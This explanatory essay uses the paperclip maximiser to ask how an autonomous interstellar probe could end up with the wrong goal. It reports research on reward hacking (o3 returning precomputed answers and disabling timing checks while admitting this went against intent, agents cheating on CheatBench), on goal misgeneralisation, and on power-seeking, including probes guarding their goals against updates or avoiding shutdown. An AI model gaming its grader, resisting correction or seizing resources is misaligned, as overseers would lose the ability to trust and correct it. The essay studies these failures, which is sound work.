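# The paperclip maximiser and the interstellar AI probe

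## What is a paperclip maximiser, and what would an interstellar AI probe be?

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. Philosophers and AI researchers have used it since 2003 to think about a machine that is extremely good at achieving a worthless goal. An interstellar AI probe would be an uncrewed spacecraft that flies to another star and runs itself there, since signals from Earth would take years to reach it. Nobody has built one. The two ideas belong together because a probe launched with a goal its builders never intended would be far out of their reach. Some proposed designs also include mines, factories and the means to build more probes.

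### The thought experiment

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the example into print in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). The paper is about superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He first used paperclips to warn readers not to expect humanlike motives from a machine. Its sole goal might be something as arbitrary as making paperclips, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. He used them again to describe how a project could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake in the goal system, and the machine starts to turn "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

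Nothing in the story needs malice or a breakdown. The machine works, and the trouble lies in what it works towards. A more exact version shows why it would not stop at some reasonable number of paperclips. It relies on a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as possible on average. In LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a discussion site for AI risk and rationality, the number is proportional to how many paperclips exist and how many seconds each one lasts, over the whole lifetime of the universe. Before acting, the agent works out the expected utility of each action *a* that it has considered:

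EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

For each possible action, the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome *o* that might follow by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Offered a choice between a certain thousand paperclips and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a million equally durable ones, it takes the gamble, which yields ten thousand on average.

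The formula does not include human beings, so their lives count neither for nor against an outcome. It also has no upper limit, and a paperclip orbiting Alpha Centauri adds as much to the total as one in an office drawer. This is why the LessWrong entry predicts that such an agent would look for efficient ways to colonise galaxies, and why Bostrom's version included space from the start.

Paperclips are the agent's final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake. It wants rockets, energy and its own survival only as means to that end, so these are instrumental goals. ("Wants" here describes how the agent picks its actions and implies nothing about feelings.) Bostrom later argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek many of the same means, a thesis called instrumental convergence.

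### Where it came from, and two ways to read it

Bostrom may not have been the first to describe a paperclip maximiser. On 11 March 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who became one of the best-known writers on AI risk, mentioned in passing a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" in a message to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August, and it was on his website within days.

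That puts Yudkowsky's post more than four months ahead. But authors submit conference papers well before the conference, so Bostrom could have written his example before or after March. He cited two of Yudkowsky's other works but credited nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky remembers a still earlier post of his own and in February 2023 offered $200 to anyone who could find it, apparently without result. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, now credits Yudkowsky's post. An older version of the entry credited conversations between the two men. They may also have thought of paperclips independently, and the different uses they made of the example fit that explanation fairly well.

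In Bostrom's account, the designers get the goal wrong. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the objective people give the machine differs from what they meant. In the best-known version, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the managers of a factory put an AI in charge of production and tell it to maximise paperclips. In his vaguer 2003 wording, the programmers made a mistake in the goal system, and he did not specify that anyone had asked for paperclips.

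Yudkowsky has since explained that he had something else in mind, a failure of inner alignment, in which people aim for a sensible goal but the process that produces the AI gives it a different, seemingly arbitrary one that nobody chose. In a 2018 clarification, he described a superintelligence whose goal happens to be best satisfied, per gram of matter, by tiny molecular structures that resemble paperclips. The newer name, "squiggle maximiser", is meant to stop readers from assuming that someone foolishly told an AI to make paperclips. According to the Alignment Forum entry, paperclips served as the example because nobody was likely to build such a machine and because, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, they stir no strong feelings.

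If Bostrom's reading is right, the remedy is to write the probe's goal very carefully and check it before launch. On Yudkowsky's reading, a mission team could write a flawless goal and still launch a probe that pursues a different one, and no one could tell from reading the mission documents.

### Why a cleverer machine need not have a better goal

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence and final goals are the two axes of a graph, nearly every point on it stands for an agent that could exist. The thesis answers a common objection, that an AI clever enough to take a planet apart would also see that paperclips are a silly thing to want. Bostrom's examples include an AI that only wants to count the grains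 of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and one that computes digits of pi for ever.

The thesis depends on defining "intelligence" narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning, and finding means to ends. To show how little this definition includes, Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but pointed out that the man could still be a superb planner. Bostrom argued similarly about morality. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, a system could plan brilliantly while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

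Bostrom allowed some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which agents are possible, not how likely they are, and not every philosopher accepts it even in this form. Bostrom also made a bolder engineering claim, that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. This claim fits a machine whose programmers write its goal by hand better than one that acquires its goal in training.

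So making a probe more intelligent would not guarantee that it had a good goal. This is a problem because an interstellar probe needs a good deal of intelligence.

### A spacecraft that has to run itself

When something goes wrong, today's space probes enter a "safe mode", and when they meet something new, they generally wait for instructions from mission control. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, point out that a probe sent to another star could not operate this way. Andreas Hein works on interstellar mission design and Stephen Baxter is a science fiction writer, and their paper draws on both literatures.

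Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is about 4.4 light-years away, so a probe in orbit there would wait almost nine years for Earth to answer a question. If the probe instead flew past at 0.1c (a tenth of the speed of light) without slowing down, the reply would have to catch up with it and would arrive nearly ten years after the question, when the probe was about a light-year beyond the star. At that speed, the probe would cover the distance between the Earth and the Sun in under an hour and a half, so it would have to make any decisions during the encounter without help from Earth.

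Two older proposals require a probe to do far more than react quickly. The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell suggested a probe that would carry a large store of its makers' knowledge and converse with any extraterrestrials it met. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce, with one part that copies the instructions and another that uses them to build new versions of both parts. Later writers proposed putting such a machine on a spacecraft. This self-replicating probe, also called a von Neumann probe, would build copies of itself from local material and send them on to other stars. The physicist Frank Tipler pointed out that a civilisation would pay only for the first probe, whose descendants would explore the Galaxy at no further cost.

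Hein and Baxter sort the possibilities into four types. Some of the decisions in the right-hand column below are implications of their descriptions.

| Type | Task | What it must decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Carry out a science plan that people fixed in advance, in a system they have already studied from afar | Course corrections, repairs, the approach to orbit, which sub-probe or transmission comes first |
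| Philosopher | Do original science in unexplored conditions, with some use of local material, possibly to build copies of itself | What to investigate, which hypotheses to test, what to build |
| Founder | Prepare a home for people, which could mean altering a whole planet or raising the first colonists from embryos | Where to build, how far to change the surroundings, whether the changes have worked, how to bring up children |
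| Ambassador | Handle first contact with extraterrestrials on humanity's behalf, under rules such as non-interference and the safety of humanity | What to reveal, how to reply, when contact puts people at home in danger |

### Which of these could carry a dangerous goal?

The Explorer could hardly do so. Hein and Baxter rate their probes with a measure from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, "pragmatic general intelligence". It weights an agent's expected success at each goal in each environment by how much the goal and the environment matter, then adds up the results. An agent that scores 0.2 on each of two goals rates the same as one that scores 0.4 on a single goal. A basic Explorer's software would be trained on data from our own solar system, and its score would fall towards zero as its surroundings stopped resembling that data. A 3D printer on board would give it more possible actions,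 but its training would still fix the list. Hein and Baxter do not consider such software an agent. With bad objectives, an Explorer might photograph the wrong moon or crash into the one it was meant to study, but it could not start converting a moon into something else.

The Philosopher is the first type that could resemble a paperclip maximiser, because it sets its own goals and can build things. In Baxter's story "StarCall", a probe of this type travels for eighty years to Alpha Centauri, where it builds a propulsion station from local resources. Hein and Baxter suggest that a Philosopher's brain could be a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of its own code once it can prove that the rewrite will earn it more reward. They include the utility function among the parts it could rewrite. They ask how anyone could be sure that such a system would not take harmful actions,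 and call this an open research question. Their definition confines the Philosopher to "philosophical parameters such as planetary protection", meaning rules against contaminating other worlds, but most of the problem is how to make a probe keep to those parameters, which they do not discuss.

A Founder would have even greater reach. Its mission requires heavy industry and perhaps control of a planet's climate, so it could do large-scale damage without copying itself, and a fairly small error in its idea of a good habitat could be enough. An Ambassador could do harm with just a transmitter, for instance by telling a hostile listener about the Earth, but only if somebody is there to listen. To behave like a paperclip maximiser, it would also need a Philosopher's workshop or a Founder's industry.

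### How much of this exists in 2026

No one has launched a spacecraft on a mission to another star. Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977 to visit Jupiter and Saturn, has gone farther than any other spacecraft and is now roughly one light-day from Earth. At its speed of about 17 kilometres a second, the trip to Alpha Centauri would take more than 70,000 years. The interstellar vehicles that Hein and Baxter have in mind, such as Daedalus, Icarus and Dragonfly, are design studies.

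Spacecraft have modest autonomy today. Mars rovers can pick out interesting rocks, decide to examine them, and stop before they hit unexpected obstacles, all of which falls within the Explorer class. Self-replication is further off. The robotic replicators that Hein and Baxter review assemble copies from prefabricated parts, whereas a probe would have to mine and refine whatever it found, and the ores on an asteroid may be quite unlike those on a moon.

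Hein and Baxter expected both the first interstellar missions and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks) by about mid-century. Since 2018, AI has advanced faster than that date suggested, but starflight has not. Weight is one obstacle, as they estimated that a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain would still weigh dozens to hundreds of tons in the 2050s, while Voyager 1 weighs less than one ton. They extrapolated this estimate from the hardware trends of 2018, and nobody knows whether a capable AI needs as much computing power as a brain. They also listed protecting the computer from radiation in interstellar space as a neglected problem.

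### Who launches the probe

Everything so far leaves open who sends the probe, and two quite different cases hide behind that question.

People might launch a probe for their own purposes and get its goal wrong. It would start small, with only the mass and energy its owners could send. Its mission would probably have natural limits, such as surveying one planetary system and reporting back. The owners, still at home, could notice strange reports and would be eager to correct the fault, though correction would be slow. Tipler's argument about cost is the main reason to think they might choose a self-replicating design anyway.

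The other possibility is that an AI launches the probe after escaping human direction, as in Bostrom's original story. In 2003 Bostrom listed von Neumann probes among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop, along with advanced weapons and very powerful computers. If such an AI gave a probe a worthless goal, the probe would be working as intended when it pursued that goal. The AI would be a far better engineer than any human team and would have good reason to make sure the goal survived the journey. The only people at home who would want to correct the probe would already have lost control of the AI that sent it.

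If people commission a probe but leave the design to an AI that secretly has other aims, the probe would serve the AI's goal, so it belongs with the AI-launched kind. The two kinds also differ in when the harm begins. Bostrom's machine uses up the Earth before it turns to space, so the disaster for humanity comes before the probe departs. When a human-launched probe departs, the Earth is still intact, and any harm would begin light-years away.

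## How could a probe end up with the wrong goal?

A human-launched probe would end up with the wrong goal by accident, either because its builders chose a poor measure of success or because it learned a goal in training that they did not intend. AI researchers have seen both happen, first in simple video games and more recently in large language models.

### The survey probe

In this invented example, an agency sends a Philosopher-type probe to a nearby star, where it can choose its own observations and build equipment from local material. The scientists want to understand the planets there, but software cannot measure understanding, so the engineers program the probe to maximise the amount of new data it sends home. To keep it from sending the same photograph a thousand times, they count data as new only if nobody could have predicted it from earlier transmissions.

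At first this works well. The probe maps the largest planet and then the moons, and the count rises with every discovery. After a few years it has made the easy discoveries. Another picture of a grey plain adds little to the count, because the probe could have predicted most of it from the last one.

A detector pointed at nothing produces an endless supply of random static. The static is unpredictable, so every bit of it counts as new under the engineers' definition. A probe that compares its options only by the number of new bits will therefore fill its transmissions with static.

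Suppose the engineers anticipated this and excluded noise. The probe could still create events nobody has ever seen by steering one comet after another into a moon and recording the collisions. A rule against collisions would be awkward to write because some are useful experiments, such as when NASA crashed spacecraft into the Moon and an asteroid to study the effects. If the probe recorded more collisions than its radio could report, it might mine a moon, the nearest large source of building material, to make a bigger transmitter.

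The probe has not broken down or disobeyed. The static is merely useless, while the collisions yield real science but have consequences the scientists would have refused to accept. The transmitter uses up something they sent the probe to study.

### When a measure becomes a target

Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. New data stands in for something harder to measure, and it does so fairly well until a system optimises hard for it.

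In a made-up example of where it fails, the probe has ten days at one moon. The first day of surveying yields 20 units of new data, and each later day yields 2 fewer, down to 2 on the tenth. All of this data is worth having. A day of static yields 15 units that count as new but are worth nothing. In each successive row of the table, the probe considers more kinds of plan, then picks the plan with the highest count.

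| Best plan the probe has found | New data counted | Value to the scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Survey for two days, then stop | 38 | 38 |
| Survey for all ten days | 110 | 110 |
| Survey for three days, record static for seven | 159 | 54 |
| Turn up the detector so that static yields 25 units a day, and record it for ten days | 250 | 0 |
| Spend five days turning the moon into a transmitter, then send static for five days at 200 units a day | 1,000 | −40 |

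The last figure assumes that the scientists would have given up 40 units of data to keep the moon. The columns match in the top two rows, so engineers who tested only those plans would conclude that their measure was perfect. From the third row on, every improvement in the probe's planning makes the mission worse.

Real systems behave like this too. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier studies of this behaviour. Alexander Pan and colleagues found across four domains that stronger optimisation can raise the proxy score while performance on the intended objective falls. Leo Gao and colleagues found much the same with reward models, learned systems that score an AI's answers during training.

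Could careful engineers close the gap between the proxy and the intention? Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that they could not, for two reasons. People cannot fully translate what they want into a formula, and training never produces a system that satisfies its formula exactly. They split the second shortfall into three errors:

total error = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

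Optimisation error arises because training stops before it reaches the best solution, and approximation error because the model is too limited to represent that solution. Estimation error comes from learning on a finite sample of situations instead of the full range the system will meet. Maier and colleagues think estimation error matters most of the three, because it changes the objective the system learns from. This error would be very large for an interstellar probe.

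They also claim that under strong optimisation the likely default is a reversal like the one in the table, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. They cite mathematical work showing that such a reversal can happen. Their claim that it is the likely default is a judgement, based on their view that real gaps are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a milder outcome. Every trained system has some gap of this kind, and most do little harm. A probe with modest planning ability and no factory would probably stay near the top of the table, however crude its measure.

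OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets the company audited, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins, and the habit also spread to responses without the personality. Users and employees noticed because they were reading the answers every day. Even so, the next model was already in training when OpenAI found the cause.

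### The right reward and the wrong lesson

Suppose the agency replaces the data count with a panel of planetary scientists, who grade the probe's reports on thousands of simulated missions and reward only real insight. The probe could still learn to pursue data. If the best reports in the simulations also contained the most new data, a probe that learned to send new data would earn about the same grades as one that learned what the scientists cared about.

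This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but departs from the intended one in new surroundings. It roughly matches Yudkowsky's reading of the paperclip story, while the badly chosen count roughly matches Bostrom's. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a project can have both problems at once.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the first experimental examples of the problem. They trained agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level full of enemies and obstacles and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random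 places, the agent still dodged the enemies skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Counting coins alone could have hidden the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training got the coin in 59% of the altered levels, but mostly because the coin happened to be on its way. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

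Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which an agent fails to act sensibly in an unfamiliar environment. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, showed why the difference matters using an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which did little harm. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It could observe those penalties, and it would have scored better if it had simply got stuck.

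Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained small models on multiple-choice maths problems where the correct answer was always option A. On problems with shuffled answers, Llama 3.1-8B then scored 31%, compared with 82% without the biased training. Some models still did the maths. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, worked out the right answer but then chose a wrong option, usually A, on 66% of the problems according to an AI judge, though a simpler check of the final number gave 19%. The larger Qwen models mostly did not learn this bias. Retraining on shuffled problems helped unevenly, and two runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still picked A about 84% of the time in other subjects afterwards.

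These are small models in an artificial set-up. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for something similar in o3, a frontier model of 2025, using snapshots from a training run that included no safety training. The researchers tested whether the model had learned to do what its developers intended or whatever the automated grader would reward. The two usually coincide, so they fine-tuned copies of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the two differed. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and taught the other the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

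A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, so beliefs about the grader affected the model's behaviour more as training went on. The result may not carry over to released models, which also go through safety training.

A goal of pleasing the grader is harder to train away than a goal of running to the right. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their agent by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, because an agent that runs to the end of those levels can miss the reward. But a system that correctly guesses what the grader wants would score well in any level added to its training. On the survey mission, the grading panel stays on Earth. Højmark and colleagues warn that nothing keeps a system that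 aims to please the grader acting as its developers intended once the grader is gone.

### When a means becomes an end

Another version of this failure appears on long missions. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small grid world where monsters chased it. Shields gave protection but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around for that long, so picking up shields was nearly always sensible. When the researchers let the agent run for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters early but kept gathering shields it no longer needed, and collected fewer apples as a result.

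Langosco and colleagues saw the same thing with keys. Their agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. The agents in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also remained capable but collected more keys than they needed.

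One explanation is that a means is often rewarded sooner and more regularly than the end it serves, which makes it easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected humans for how many descendants they left but produced people who care more about food and love. The survey probe would spend decades saving power and stocking spare parts, and perhaps a few years doing science. If spare parts had been scarce in all its training missions, it might keep making them at the target star long after it had enough.

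The agents' goals did not change during these tests, so this was not goal drift. Training had left open whether the agents sought shields as a means or an end, and the longer run showed which. This failure is also the easiest to fix, provided that someone thinks of it. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200. Long training episodes are feasible for a probe too, because engineers can simulate a century of flight much faster than real time.

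### A place nobody can test in

What they cannot do is let the probe practise at its destination. This is where Hein and Baxter expect an Explorer's score to fall towards zero. To put that formally, they write Goertzel's measure as:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g)

Here π is the probe's software, V is its expected success at goal *g* in environment μ, and ν and γ are the weights for environments and goals. They write ν_solsys for the mix of environments in our own solar system, and "sim" for the similarity between two mixes, which equals 1 when they are identical. Their claim is then:

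Π(π_Explorer) → 0 as sim(ν, ν_solsys) → 0

Hein and Baxter assume this without deriving it, but the assumption is reasonable for software that can only recognise what it has seen before.

It describes lost competence, though, and the dangerous case is a probe that stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. The formula gives a dead probe zero for understanding the planets, and it gives the same score to a probe that is turning a moon into a transmitter. Rewards in this measure run from 0 to 1, so no probe can score lower than one that does nothing. In Shah's experiment, the agent that followed the wrong guide did much worse than if it had done nothing.

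Better adaptation, which Hein and Baxter propose for their Philosopher, could remedy a probe's lost competence but would not correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point about agents that plan with a model of the world. If the part of the agent that judges outcomes is biased, a more accurate world model lets the agent plan more competently towards the wrong outcome.

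Telescopes would help somewhat, because engineers could use what astronomers find to build simulations for training. Hein and Baxter expect the target to have been studied well before launch. But the amount of training matters less than whether it includes situations where following a proxy doesn't achieve the intended goal. The agent in *CoinRun* trained on 100,000 different levels and still learned the wrong goal, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every level. Langosco's team could fix this with a few altered levels because they knew which feature to change. A mission team would have to guess which regularities of our solar system wouldn't hold at another star.

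The same ignorance undermines the data count, since the engineers would write its definition and exceptions without knowing what data would be easy to collect in the new system. Misleading tests are already a problem on Earth. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that its pre-release tests had not predicted incidents in which models that had been told they were in a simulation attacked real computer systems.

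A probe that finished its training on arrival might use up a moon, which would not grow back, before it learned restraint. Shah and colleagues tried something similar with an agent that earned rewards for chopping down trees, learned as it went, and could never restart. It became good at chopping before it learned restraint, and stripped most of its worlds bare. It eventually learned to chop sustainably, because a few trees always grew back. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct.

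An AI that launched a probe for its own purposes would face the same difficulties if it trained new software for the journey. It might avoid some of them by sending a copy of itself.

### Would a cleverer probe know what its builders meant?

Unlike the agents in the game experiments, which knew nothing about people, a current language model told to maximise new data would understand that the scientists did not want static. But the record of reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by a route its designers did not intend, suggests that this understanding helps less than one might hope.

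Older programs that exploited their scoring could not have known that they were cheating, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that some newer models do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, asked o3 to write a fast piece of code. The model instead found the answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and disabled the synchronisation needed for accurate timing. Asked ten times whether such a plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On another task it planned to cheat in 80% of runs, whether or not the prompt included "Please do not cheat". However, METR found cheating in only 0.7% of o3's runs across one large set of tasks. Cheating was over 43 times more common on a second set, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring function there.

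Newer models respond better to instructions, though not all do. Phan and colleagues gave nine current agents difficult assignments that called for honest work and planted an opportunity to cheat in each, such as a file containing another candidate's answer. Averaged over ten kinds of task, cheating scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Adding the words "Don't cheat!" cut GPT-6 Astra's score from 47% to 3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75% to 59%. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs because using them would misrepresent its abilities, then opened the file in its next action.

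It is less clear whether greater capability makes cheating more common. On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, noticed fewer of the planted opportunities to cheat and took fewer of those they noticed. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) compares several other studies and finds mixed results. Two report that more capable models cheat more, each with one model family as an exception, and another reports that they cheat less.

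Models can also still misunderstand their task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), frontier models played text versions of simple grid worlds with a visible score and a hidden safety objective. They often scored well but did badly on the safety objective, and in one game a model that appeared to act safely had misread the situation. Reinforcement learning did not fix the problem in smaller models, which settled on a strategy that earned reward before they ever found the safe one.

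All this cheating took place on narrow tasks and was far less serious than dismantling a moon. METR called what it saw relatively benign and easy to spot. For the survey probe, the evidence makes an innocent misreading of "new data" less likely than it was for the programs of a decade ago. It is less reassuring about a probe that knows the static is worthless and sends it anyway because training rewarded the count. The task itself may also encourage cheating. When Phan and colleagues reworded a chess test so that it no longer asked agents to beat the best chess programs, which they could not do honestly, GPT-6 Astra's cheating fell from 90% to 15%. A probe whose count must keep rising after the easy discoveries are over faces a similar demand.

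## Would a wrong goal make the probe seize resources and copy itself?

It might, depending on the goal. A probe that tries to collect as much new data as possible can use more matter as long as any is left. One that has to survey a single planetary system and then stop has much less use for it, and one whose goal gives little weight to the distant future might never have a reason to travel to another star. Philosophers disagree about how much anyone can predict about a probe's behaviour before knowing its goal.

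### From many goals to the same few means

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any advanced AI would improve itself, protect itself, guard its utility function against changes, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns without any such urge, because not filing would interfere with most other things they want. Bostrom's own list of these tendencies largely overlaps with Omohundro's and includes seeking better technology.

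As a series of premises, the argument for instrumental convergence runs roughly like this:

1. The agent has a final goal that depends on what happens in the future.
2. For almost any such goal, survival, resources, better technology and an unchanged goal would make success more likely.
3. A capable agent notices this, and pursues these means whenever they are worth more than they cost.
4. They usually are worth more than they cost.
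5. So agents with very different final goals will usually pursue them.

Bostrom's own statement goes almost directly from the second premise to the conclusion. Most of the dispute is about the fourth.

The survey probe, which maximises the new data it sends home, fits the second premise well. It has to survive to keep sending data. With more energy it could send a stronger signal, and it could turn matter from a moon into antennas, detectors and spare parts. A copy in another orbit would carry on if a collision destroyed the original. A copy at another star would find things nobody could have predicted from earlier transmissions, which would raise the count. The probe also has a reason to protect its goal. If engineers sent an update that stopped static from counting, the probe would send less static afterwards and so do worse by its present measure.

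A probe with exactly the right goal would find the same things useful, but its goal would also give some weight to leaving the moon alone.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses part of this argument mathematically. It models the world as a Markov decision process, which is a finite set of states, each with a reward, and actions that lead from one state to another. The agent adds up its rewards, multiplying each one by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step it has to wait. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible total.

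Suppose a probe can either shut down for good or keep running and settle into mapping, listening or mining. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four end states. A probe that maximises only its long-run average reward goes to whichever state has a reward of 4, so it shuts down in 6 of the 24 cases and keeps running in the other 18. With 999 activities instead of three, it would shut down in one case out of a thousand.

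To define "most" in their theorems, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. They prove that at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the side with more options as favour the other side. The result requires that the smaller set of options would fit inside the larger one after relabelling the states, and some conditions on how the agent can reach the options must also hold.

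They define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions *R*:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the best total the agent can achieve starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer affect, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a probe that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A probe that can choose freely between two lasting states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

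The proofs cover optimal agents in a finite, fully observable world, and no real probe would meet those conditions. An agent with no foresight (γ = 0) considers only the next reward, so later options don't affect its choices. In some environments, gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers the same theorems and still describes the idea that such agents would seek nearly all available resources as speculation. The theorems therefore bear on whether the survey probe would resist being switched off, but they don't show that it would mine the moon.

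These theorems also do not cover an agent whose goal came from imperfect training. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar partly filled this gap in 2023. They argued formally that an agent that learns one of the several goals that fit its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* also says that nobody knows whether today's frontier systems treat shutdown as something to avoid, and that Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward. Maier and colleagues expect strongly optimised systems to end in loss of control, but their argument assumes instrumental convergence.

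### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that shuffling rewards reveals little about how any particular agent will behave. In one example from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but nothing about his upbringing makes that swap at all likely. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffles that would make him a criminal, without making him any more dangerous.

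He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does harmless things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either this would work, and engineers have an easy way to make an AI safe, or a clever agent would regard all of Dreamland as much the same as being switched off, and counting states was a poor way to predict its behaviour.

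I think this objection rules out using the theorems as a forecast. Turner and colleagues point out that designers try to choose good rewards, but add that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find. The case against the survey probe does not need shuffling, though, because we know the probe's goal and can work out what would serve it.

Thorstad's other objection is about how strongly an AI would want power. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to want power so much that it accepted permanently disempowering everyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation states, which can seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least modestly about the people in those countries.

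This is more reassuring about people than about uninhabited moons, since a probe could have scruples about harming humans and still dismantle a moon. Thorstad also relies on the moral understanding of language models. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused. But a model that can identify the right answer may not act on it. METR found that o3 agreed that its cheating went against the user's intention and planned to cheat anyway.

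Gallow challenges the fourth premise in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible wouldn't hoard resources, because that would make you wait longer.

To test the general claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are random. Each complete way the world could turn out gets its own value, independent of the others. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one would keep her alive and the other would kill her. When she has more options or faces a series of choices, she leans towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later. In one illustration with three acts, her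 chances of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow finds no bias towards survival, resources or technology as such.

Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

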